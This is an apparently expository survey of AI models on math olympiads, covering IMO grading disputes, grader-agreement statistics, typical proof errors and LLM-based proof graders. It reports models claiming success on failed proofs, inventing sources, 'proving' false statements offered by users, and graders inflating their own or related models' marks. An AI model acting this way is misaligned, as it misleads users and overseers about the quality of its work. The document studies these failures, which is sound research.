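In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO and earned 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, wrote that IMO coordinators had graded and certified Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students' scripts. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who graded its proofs independently and all had to agree on the final scores, according to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Myers did not think that any of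 the 91 IMO coordinators had marked OpenAI's proofs.

Requiring all three graders to agree is a safeguard, because the other two could not outvote a grader who found a serious gap or average the problem away. But OpenAI chose the graders itself, and since the official marking schemes are confidential, the graders presumably had to decide how many points to deduct for a small omission. The gold medal threshold in 2025 was 35, as Junyan Xu notes in Jiang's thread, so losing one point on any of the five solutions would have meant silver instead of gold. How strict the graders were about minor gaps could therefore decide the medal, even if nobody doubted that the model had solved the problems.

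OpenAI's writing style made such judgements harder. One participant in the thread found its proofs unreadable and worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Another skimmed some of them and thought the mathematics was clear. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said graders had found Google DeepMind's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

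Google DeepMind's use of the word "officially" was also open to dispute. A grader at the contest complained in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that employees of an unnamed AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from going through the channels that the contest's leading officials endorse. In coordination, markers work from an agreed scheme and can take hard cases to the problem captain, but a coordinator approached at a dinner may have access to neither.

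This complaint does not show that Google DeepMind's marks were wrong. Dolinar publicly confirmed the score of 35, and Luong and Lockhart say that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct. They don't say how many coordinators marked each solution or how those coordinators resolved disagreements, so it is hard to tell how closely the process resembled normal coordination.

A correct mark also does not show how the model produced the proof. Dolinar said in a closing-day statement, reproduced in Jiang's thread, that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or confirm how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. Luong and Lockhart likewise state in their announcement that the IMO's review did not cover their system or processes.

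In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl argues that comparing a model with students is unfair if the model picks the best of many solutions, because this is like letting several students work separately and then hand in only their best solution.

The arrangements for 2026 were closer to what Myers had asked for. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), technology companies received the problems only after the students had finished the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu, one of the two Chinese companies that reported full marks, said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for marking.

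### Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same mark, or marks within one point of each other. With either count, a 2-point disagreement is treated the same as a 7-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common alternative, weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the marks, so a 1-point difference counts as 1 and a 7-point difference counts as 49.

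Suppose two graders, A and B, mark four proofs. Writing A's mark first, they give (7,7), (0,0), (1,0) and (7,6). The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.5. To correct for chance, pair each of A's four marks with each of B's four marks, whichever proofs they belong to. The average squared difference over these 16 pairs is about 21.6. Kappa compares the two averages:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference on the same proof}}{\text{average squared difference over all pairs of marks}}=1-\frac{0.5}{21.6}\approx0.98.$$

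A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree only as much as they would if their marks were shuffled at random. The value can also be negative.

If we add a fifth proof with a fatal error that B misses, A gives it 0 and B gives it 7. The average squared difference on the same proof jumps to 10.2, but the average over all pairs rises only to 22.6, so kappa falls by almost half, to 0.55.

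Kappa also depends on how varied the marks are, so it can be misleading when a model fails nearly every problem. If grader B gives ten proofs a 0 each and grader A does the same except for a single 1, they agree on nine of the ten proofs. Kappa is still 0, because shuffling the marks among the proofs would produce the same amount of disagreement.

| Example | Identical marks | Within one point | Kappa |
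|---|---|---|---|
| Four proofs | 50% | 100% | 0.98 |
| The same four and a missed fatal error | 40% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Ten proofs from a weak model | 90% | 100% | 0 |

Graders can also have a high kappa but report different success rates. In the four-proof example, A gives full marks to two proofs and B to one, so the single-attempt success rate is 50% by A's grades and 25% by B's. The difference between 7 and 6 hardly affects kappa but determines whether a proof counts as a success. When the fifth proof is added, both graders report a success rate of 40%, even though they disagree about which proofs succeeded.

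In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs to make 48 solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems. Two experts marked the solutions independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76. They gave identical marks to 58% of the solutions and marks within one point of each other to 85%. Their marks differed by more than two points on 6%, or about three solutions.

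None of these disagreements can have been as large as a 0 against a 7. The root mean square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) was 1.09, so the squared differences over the 48 proofs add up to about 57. A 0 against a 7 would account for 49 of that, leaving about 8 for the other 19 or so disagreements, which is too little because each contributes at least 1.

Ospanov and colleagues also had two experts check a sample of 50 proofs in which a language model had planted the errors. This time the experts never differed by more than one point, but a smaller share of their marks, 51%, were identical. Kappa was 0.78, hardly higher than before, most likely because the marks in this sample were less spread out.

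For comparison, Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable kappa for automated scoring in education. They also cite about 90% agreement when competition graders only have to decide whether a proof is right or wrong. Agreement may be lower on ordinary model proofs than on their 48 solutions, because they designed the planted errors to match items in the marking scheme. A model can make a mistake that the scheme doesn't cover, or reach a partial result by an unfamiliar route.

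The experts' marks on the 48 solutions differed by 0.62 points on average. This is small compared with the 7 points for a complete proof, but Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1 averaged only a third of a point per proof at USAMO 2025. Experts probably differ less on hopeless attempts than on carefully damaged proofs. Even so, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two weak models could as easily reflect differences between the graders as between the models.

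## How model proofs fail while looking right

A mark out of 7 doesn't show where a proof went wrong, so Petrov and colleagues had their judges record the first wrong or poorly explained step in each failed attempt at the USAMO 2025 problems. The judges classified each error as one of logic, assumption, creativity, or algebra and arithmetic.

### The four classes

A logic error is a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7 made one on Problem 2, which asks for a proof that a polynomial $P$ has a nonreal root. $P$ has degree $n$, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots, and for some $k$ less than $n$, every real polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. A natural approach is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for $k$ of them that give a divisor with no zero coefficients.

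Claude 3.7 fixed $k-1$ of the roots, which leaves at least two candidates for the last one. It argued that the two candidates cannot both make the same coefficient zero, and concluded that one of them must leave every coefficient nonzero. But each candidate may fail at a different coefficient. Suppose that $k=3$, the roots are 1, 2, $-3$ and $-\tfrac23$, and the fixed roots are 1 and 2. The two candidates give

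$$(x-1)(x-2)(x+3)=x^3-7x+6,\qquad (x-1)(x-2)\left(x+\tfrac23\right)=x^3-\tfrac73x^2+\tfrac43.$$

The first polynomial has no $x^2$ term and the second has no $x$ term, so neither will do.

An assumption error is the use of an unproved or false assumption. Problem 4 is to prove that a point $C$ is the midpoint of $XY$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the points where a certain circle meets line $BC$. One attempt by o3-mini tacitly assumed that $C$ lies outside this circle. The midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle, so the assumption contradicts the statement to be proved.

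In a creativity error, the whole strategy is wrong. On Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, o3-mini and most of the other models tried to prove that Bob wins. Alice has a winning strategy, so more careful work on the details could not have made these proofs correct.

The last class covers serious miscalculations. On Problem 5, the original DeepSeek-R1 tested $k=4$ with $n=7$, where the sum must be divisible by 8. The correct sum is

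$$\sum_{i=0}^{7}\binom{7}{i}^4=2\,(1^4+7^4+21^4+35^4)=3{,}395{,}016=8\cdot 424{,}377.$$

DeepSeek-R1 computed the total as 1,894,391 and concluded that $k=4$ fails. The terms come in equal pairs, so the total has to be even, and a parity check would have caught the error.

Logic errors were the most common type. Critical miscalculations were uncommon except in the original DeepSeek-R1, and the May version made none.

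Recording only the first error avoids counting the same mistake several times. Once DeepSeek-R1 had concluded that $k=4$ fails, everything it deduced from that was unreliable, even if the deductions were valid. The rule also gives each attempt a single class, but it hides later errors that may be just as serious.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this. In the problem, $n$ blocks each weigh at least 1 and together weigh $2n$. The solver must show that for every $r$ from 0 to $2n-2$, some of the blocks have a total weight between $r$ and $r+2$. The model claimed that any two different totals are at least 1 apart, which is false for blocks weighing 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. It then treated each total as *at most* 1 above the previous one, a different claim that the proof needed. A grader using the first-error rule would record only the false claim, but the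 proof would fail even if that claim were true.

### Two larger collections of marked proofs

Six problems are too few to show how common these errors are. Mahdavi and colleagues used 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO Shortlists, the candidates from which the jury picks each year's contest problems. Seven evaluators, who were former national olympiad medallists or had doctoral-level training, marked proofs by five models from late 2024 and early 2025. No model got more than 3.8% of the problems fully right, although the problems and solutions had been public for years.

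The evaluators sorted the errors into six fallacies: proof by example, proposing a method without verifying it, inventing facts, circular reasoning, trial and error, and calculation mistakes. Unlike Petrov and colleagues, they could assign several fallacies to one proof. Inventing facts was the most common fallacy for four of the five models.

The largest of these collections is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems are at high school level and the rest are at undergraduate level. The corpus has four parts, which share some problems.

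| Part | Problems | Proofs | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 676 | 3,331 | 15 contests, including the IMO Shortlist, the USAMO and the Baltic Way |
| PutnamBench | 114 | 564 | the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest |
| MathArena | 112 | 438 | four final-answer contests from 2025, including the AIME |
| Best-of-n | 152 | 729 | the Balkan and IMO shortlists and the USAMO |

Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, graded the proofs over four weeks. They saw each anonymised proof beside a reference solution, if there was one, marked it correct or incorrect, and gave a short reason. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 of the 7 points, which is more lenient than requiring full marks. But the judges had to reject any proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, extended a pattern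 without proof, or cited a source they could not easily find.

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, they also began to receive a list by o4-mini of possible problems with each proof. This could have biased them towards o4-mini's opinion. Dekoninck and colleagues checked how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

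Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives $p\approx5\%$. The true error rate may be higher, because a subtle gap that fools one judge is likely to fool the other. Most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked and not from unclear instructions, so even experts miss flaws in these proofs.

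The judges accepted 43% of all the proofs. The researchers chose contests on which they expected models to succeed about half the time, so this figure doesn't measure olympiad performance in general.

### Recurring patterns

Models often check a few cases and then state the result for all cases. On USAMO Problem 2, Flash-Thinking took the polynomial with roots $1,2,\dots,n$ and correctly showed that it has a divisor with no zero coefficients. It then concluded that the same holds for every polynomial with real roots. Its example works because all the roots are positive, so nothing cancels. The difficulty in the general proof is that terms can cancel when the roots have both signs, as in $(x-1)(x+1)=x^2-1$.

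The Open Proof Corpus has a similar case from geometry. Grok 3 Mini had to show that certain points lie on a triangle's inscribed circle. It considered an equilateral triangle and one other triangle, found that the numbers did not quite match, and attributed the discrepancies to rounding errors. The result is true, but the model did not prove it.

Models also call crucial steps trivial, as o3-mini frequently did at the USAMO. Sometimes the missing step contains the whole difficulty of the problem, as in a proof reproduced by Mahdavi and colleagues about a network of 2,019 users. If $A$ is friends with both $B$ and $C$, who are not friends with each other, then $B$ and $C$ can become friends while $A$ loses both as friends. The task is to show that some sequence of these changes leaves everyone with at most one friend. The model suggested repeating the change until this happens, and asserted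 that a change is always possible while anyone has two friends. But three users who are friends only with one another have two friends each, and no change can affect them. A proof must find a sequence that avoids such dead ends, which the attempt did not mention.

Gemini 2.5 Pro often invented sources when it was stuck. All four of its attempts at USAMO Problem 6, the cupcake problem, cited works that Petrov and colleagues could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. The "Fair Partition Lemma" it attributed to this paper is almost the problem itself, but omits the condition that each person's groups consist of consecutive cupcakes. The lemma is false without that condition, and researchers in fair division know counterexamples with three people. In the Open Proof Corpus, the model cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist in more than 15 solutions, including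 one to a problem about contestants queueing outside a restaurant.

A model often repeated the same wrong strategy in all its attempts at a USAMO problem, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that an answer is right. For example, four proofs that Bob wins a game can all come from the same mistake.

Most failed attempts at USAMO Problem 4, a geometry problem, used brute-force algebra, like the correct ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models switch to classical geometric arguments on harder problems, where calculation becomes impractical, and then confuse angles. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified $BD$ as the base of an isosceles triangle $PBD$, which makes the angles at $B$ and $D$ equal, but it treated the angles at $P$ and $D$ as equal instead.

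Some models have an odd habit of boxing a final answer unprompted. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly concluded that the solutions are all the even numbers. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and that "the minimal solution is typically expected", and boxed 2, although the prompt had asked for a proof and did not mention a box. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro put its entire proof in a box.

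### Claiming success

Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models tested on USAMO 2025 almost always claimed to have succeeded. Petrov and colleagues mention only two notable exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 said it could not produce a rigorous solution.

The Open Proof Corpus gives a better estimate because Dekoninck and colleagues told the models to say so if they were unsure of a step or couldn't prove it. In only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs they examined, under 7%, did the model say it could not solve the problem. All but five of the 114 came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to give a wrong proof than to admit failure. For the other models, the absence of an admission is almost no evidence that the proof is right.

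### Right answers with invalid proofs

On problems with a final answer, a correct answer can make a bad proof look better than it is. One shortlist problem asks for all functions $f$ from the integers to the integers such that

$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))$$

for all $a$ and $b$. In an attempt that Mahdavi and colleagues reproduce, the model tried $f(n)=kn+c$ and found the right solutions, $f(n)=0$ and $f(n)=2n+c$. It dismissed all other functions on the grounds that they lead to "more complex conditions" that are hard to satisfy.

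The missing proof is short. The right-hand side depends only on $a+b$, so replacing the pair $(a,b)$ with $(0,a+b)$ doesn't change it. The left-hand sides must then be equal too:

$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(0)+2f(a+b).$$

Setting $a=1$ gives $f(b+1)-f(b)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(2)-f(0)\bigr)$, which is the same for every $b$. So $f$ must have the form $kn+c$, and the model's calculation finishes the problem.

Mahdavi and colleagues measured how often this happens on the shortlist problems that have a final answer.

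| Model | Correct final answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The percentages in the last column probably come from very few proofs, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven. They are too imprecise to rank the five models, but the difference between the two columns is large for every model.

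The Open Proof Corpus shows a smaller gap, with newer models and generally easier problems. For its MathArena part, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions with a correct final answer and had judges check the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers alone. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost about 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%, falling to 59.5%. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

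### Proofs of false statements

Any proof of a false statement must be wrong, so a grader can reject it without finding the error. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used this to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept a user's mistaken claim. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 contests and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible but false statements. An IMO medallist revised these and discarded the bad ones, which left 504.

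One of them is USAMO Problem 2 with the conclusion reversed, so the model has to prove that $P$ has *no* nonreal root. The polynomial $x^2+1$ with $k=1$ is a counterexample. It satisfies the condition because it has no real divisor of degree 1, but both its roots are nonreal.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still gave "proofs" of 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. An automated grader classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

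Most models were more likely to accept a false statement if they could not solve the original problem. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 47.7% of the problems it had failed and 21.5% of the problems it had solved. The 21.5% is perhaps more worrying, because GPT-5 had shown that it could prove the true result. Solving the original made little difference for Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

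In *BrokenMath*, Petrov and colleagues also tried several remedies. Telling models to check the statement first lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points, mostly because the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the true version. A user who doesn't compare the two versions could still believe the false one. Asking models how confident they were helped little. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good behaviour reduced its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

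### Training on final answers

Petrov and colleagues, in their USAMO study, and Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that these failures come partly from how companies train the models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer in a box so that the program can find it.

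A reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish a proof from a lucky guess, and it gives a model no reason to admit failure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average, while admitting failure earns 0, so guessing is never worse, however small $p$ is.

QwQ's boxed 2 is the most direct evidence for this explanation, since the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one to meet a requirement that existed only in its training. The types of error also fit, as Mahdavi and colleagues found that trial and error and proof by example were more common on problems with a final answer, where a guess can be right. On problems without one, models more often invented facts or proposed methods without verifying them.

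However, neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for valid proofs, and compare their errors. Final-answer training also does not explain why o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with similar answer scores, differed so much in their proofs. Other parts of training may also matter. Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini's invented citations come from training with internet access, which the model did not have during the test. *BrokenMath* cites earlier research in which human feedback favoured persuasive but untruthful responses, and training on such feedback could also teach a model to overclaim.

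### Which errors remain in 2026

At USAMO 2026, the best model made few of these errors. GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the points, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the expanded MathArena project. But the same paper found that most models still claim to prove false statements when the mathematics is harder. Its BrokenArXiv test alters results from the abstracts of recent research papers to make them false. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it.

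GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, so it offered a proof of more than a quarter of the false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time, though it had earned 95.2% on the same USAMO, so a model can earn nearly full marks on an olympiad paper and still offer proofs of most false research statements. The test counts both kinds of pass together, so it doesn't measure how often a model admits that it is stuck.

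Identifying a statement as false doesn't guarantee a sound response. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a false university-level theorem about minimum spanning trees, which are networks that connect a set of points with the lowest total edge weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 "proved" the theorem using made-up facts. GPT-5 Pro identified it as false, but then "proved" a different false claim. On a false statement in algebra, o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute it but still concluded that it was true.

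Olympiad combinatorics also remains difficult, even for the strongest of these models. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 combinatorics problems and used a language model to mark the proofs. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 65.4%. Of the proofs that fell short of full marks, 41.2% lacked the central idea and 20.0% proved or optimised the wrong thing. False lemmas, faulty induction, unjustified leaps and incomplete cases made up 25.5%, and most of the rest had formatting problems or no score. These shares combine all ten models, the weakest of which averaged 16.8%, so they don't show which errors are typical of GPT-5.5.

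Models also still skip the hard step. In experiments on open research problems, *QED* (2026) found that models often recognised what they had to prove but covered it with phrases such as "clearly, X holds", while explaining routine steps at length. They also switched strategies too readily when they met a fixable difficulty. In 2025, by contrast, models had tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in separate attempts. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audited eight flawed proofs by a Flash model and attributed all eight failures to "premise smuggling", which means relying on an unjustified claim. With so few proofs, all from one model, the audit cannot show how common premise smuggling is elsewhere.

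All these tests came too early to include the systems that earned full marks at the IMO in July 2026. Those systems solved all six problems, so their IMO results cannot show whether they would admit failure on a problem they could not solve.

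## Grading by language model against a reference solution

A basic automated grader sends a language model a single prompt containing the problem, a reference solution, the marking scheme and the candidate proof. The model writes an assessment that ends with a mark, which a program extracts.

A reference solution can make grading much easier. For example, a reference for USAMO 2025 Problem 3 proves that Alice wins, so the grader can reject any proof that Bob wins. The reference helps less when a proof reaches the right conclusion by a different method, because the grader then has to check an unfamiliar argument.

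### ProofAutoGrader

Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs against a reference solution. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert IMO grader and explains the four marks it may give (7, 6, 1 and 0). It describes the reference solution as correct but not as the only valid approach. The problem's marking scheme takes precedence over the general scale.

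The model must first study the reference solution and the marking scheme, then check every step of the candidate proof, assess how much progress it makes and choose a mark. The prompt also includes a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The response must contain the reasoning and exactly one mark between a pair of tags. The program reads the first tagged mark, so it would record an earlier provisional mark in the same tags instead of the final one.

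ProofAutoGrader still misses some bad steps. In one proof, a model had two true inequalities about positive numbers,

$$x+y+z+t\ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\quad\text{and}\quad 2(x+y+z+t)\ge xyzt,$$

and concluded that $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\ge xyzt$. But two lower bounds on the same quantity don't tell us which bound is larger. The numbers 100, 1, 1 and 1 satisfy both inequalities, yet the left side of the conclusion is about 25 and the right side is 100. Luong and colleagues report that the grader often fails to notice errors of this kind.

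ProofAutoGrader can also be too harsh. A human gave 6 points to the geometry proof whose "Key Lemma" omitted a condition, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution as wrong because the lemma was false as stated. The proof used a route that the grading scheme did not cover, so the scheme was little help in judging how serious the omission was.

Despite these mistakes, its average marks follow the human averages closely. Luong and colleagues compared the two on 840 proofs, with 14 public models each contributing one proof for each of 60 problems. The correlation between a model's average human mark and its average automated mark was 0.96 on the easier 30 problems and 0.93 on the harder 30. For 170 internal Google DeepMind systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

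One reason is that averaging removes much of the noise. If the errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{30}\approx0.37$ points, about 5% of the maximum. The models' true averages differ by far more. On the easier problems, human experts gave the weakest system 11.9% of the points and the strongest 89.0%.

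Averaging does not remove errors that all go the same way, and correlation does not detect them. A grader that added one point to every model's average would have a correlation of 1 with the human marks. This matters because Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader generally overestimates scores. A few outliers can also raise the correlation. On the harder problems, 13 of the 15 systems in the human results earned less than 25% of the points, while the other two earned 37.6% and 65.7%. A grader could rank the 13 badly and its scores could still correlate well with the experts' if it gave the top two much higher scores.

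ProofAutoGrader most often confused marks of 0 and 1. This hardly affects a strong model's score, but a weak model's score may consist entirely of single points. If the grader gave a 1 instead of a 0 on three of six problems, the model would gain 3 points out of 42, or 7%. In spring 2025, most models scored less than that on the USAMO. Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results and recommend the automated grader only as a supplement to human checking.

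### Which inputs make a difference

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) first assembled a set of human-marked proofs, called ProofBench, to find out what a good grader needs. It covers 145 problems from six contests between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in total, and five experts marked them from 0 to 7. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

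Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. One example is the scheme for USAMO 2025 Problem 2, which asks for a proof that a polynomial $P$ has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes for contradiction that all the roots are real and first reduces the problem to the case where $P$ has degree $n=k+1$. Leaving out a different root each time then gives $n$ divisors of degree $n-1$, each with at least one zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only $n-2$ positions remain, and two of the divisors must have a zero in the same position. It follows that a smaller divisor has two consecutive zero coefficients, which is impossible if its roots are all real, distinct and nonzero.

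The scheme gives 1 point for the reduction and 2 points each for finding the shared position, deducing the consecutive zeros and proving that they are impossible. A proof that stops after finding the shared position gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed final lemma gets at most 5. Examples alone get no points, nor do theorems that are not applied.

Ma and colleagues then tested six models as graders, with and without the reference solution and the scheme. The table shows the average distance, in points, between each model's marks and the experts'.

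| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every model more than the reference did. Once a model had the scheme, adding the reference reduced the error only for o3 and slightly increased it for the other five. This is partly to be expected, because the scheme already lists the main steps of the reference solution.

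The table only partly supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of model matters much more than the inputs. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with o3 cuts the error by 1.16 points when neither has any extra material, but giving DeepSeek-R1 the scheme cuts it by 1.54 points.

The grading scheme helps partly because the experts used the same one, so a grader that follows it also follows their conventions. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its agreement with the experts fell. The experts' scheme awards 2 points, for instance, for finding the shared position, and a grader could not deduce that value from the mathematics.

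The extra material also corrects o3's tendency to overmark weak proofs. Without a reference or scheme, o3 marked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. It seems to have had trouble judging how far an incomplete argument was from a full proof.

The wording of the instructions had a smaller effect. With both inputs, o3 did best when it was allowed to give equivalent credit to alternative approaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when they were told to follow the scheme literally, perhaps because they gave too much credit when judging equivalence themselves.

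### Repeated marking and ProofGrader

A grader can give the same proof different marks in different runs, so Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times and combined the results. The average error was 0.98 points for a single run and 0.93 for the median of the five. Taking the mean reduced the largest errors but left fewer marks within one point of the experts'. For example, if an expert gives a proof 7 and the five runs give 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, the median is 7 but the mean is 5.8, which is more than one point too low.

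More complicated procedures did not help o3. In one, the grader first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a mark. This reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking the grader to criticise its own assessment and then give a final verdict brought little or no improvement.

The resulting system, ProofGrader, uses o3 with both inputs, the flexible instructions and several runs. It still sometimes rewards a proof that follows the structure of the marking scheme or uses sophisticated machinery, even when a central claim is false. It can also penalise false starts in proofs that end correctly, or deduct points twice for the same flaw.

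Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick good proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and human experts marked all 464. The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average human mark of 4.14, while always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. A version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48. It could not rank proofs with the same label, so it could treat a proof worth 5 and one worth 7 as equally good.

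### RefGrader

A scheme based on one solution is a poor guide to a proof that takes another route. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, address this by starting with many reference solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum and choosing the ones most similar to the candidate. The full procedure has five steps, each of which is one call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The model sorts the reference solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
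2. It finds the group closest to the candidate proof.
3. It breaks the matching reference solution into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It distributes 7 points among those ideas and writes rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate, matches the correct and incorrect parts to the new scheme, and gives a mark.

In the last step, the model treats a contradiction with the reference as an error. This is sound when both proofs concern the same objects, since the reference is correct. The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the candidate, so the grader can do them once and reuse the results. It has to repeat only the matching and the final marking for each proof.

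Two variants change how the model distributes the points. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. The other rewards milestones, which are intermediate results that a proof may reach by any method. A hybrid combines the two, and a shorter version uses the matching reference solution without making a scheme.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested these on proofs of 90 IMO Shortlist problems and on 385 *MathArena* solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO. They compared the results with those from a single call that had no reference solution. The table shows the average error in points and the quadratic weighted kappa.

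| Version | *MathArena* error | *MathArena* kappa | Shortlist error | Shortlist kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Five steps | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Five steps, harder ideas earn more | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Five steps, milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Five steps, hybrid | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

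As in ProofBench, most of the improvement came from the scheme, even though here the grader wrote the scheme itself. Averaging repeated runs of the single-call grader brought no consistent gain, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The single-call grader could usually separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3 points. On the *MathArena* solutions, its mark was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time, compared with 56% for giving every proof the most common mark. Mahdavi and colleagues had already removed most of the solutions with a human mark of 0 to balance the data, so the inflation would be worse on a full exam by a weak model, where nearly every proof deserves 0. If a grader never gave less than 3 points per problem, a model that proved nothing would still get at least 18 out of 42.

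### Inflation and self-preference

Petrov and colleagues saw inflation of about this size at USAMO 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, or more than 3 points per proof, while the human judges gave them 0.9 in total. They also found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, favoured OpenAI's models when grading.

A model that gives its own proofs high marks may prefer them, or it may be just as generous to other models' proofs. To tell which, several graders have to mark the same proofs by several models. Ma and colleagues used the three models that wrote the ProofBench proofs as graders, giving each the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows how far each grader's average mark was above or below the experts' average.

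| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

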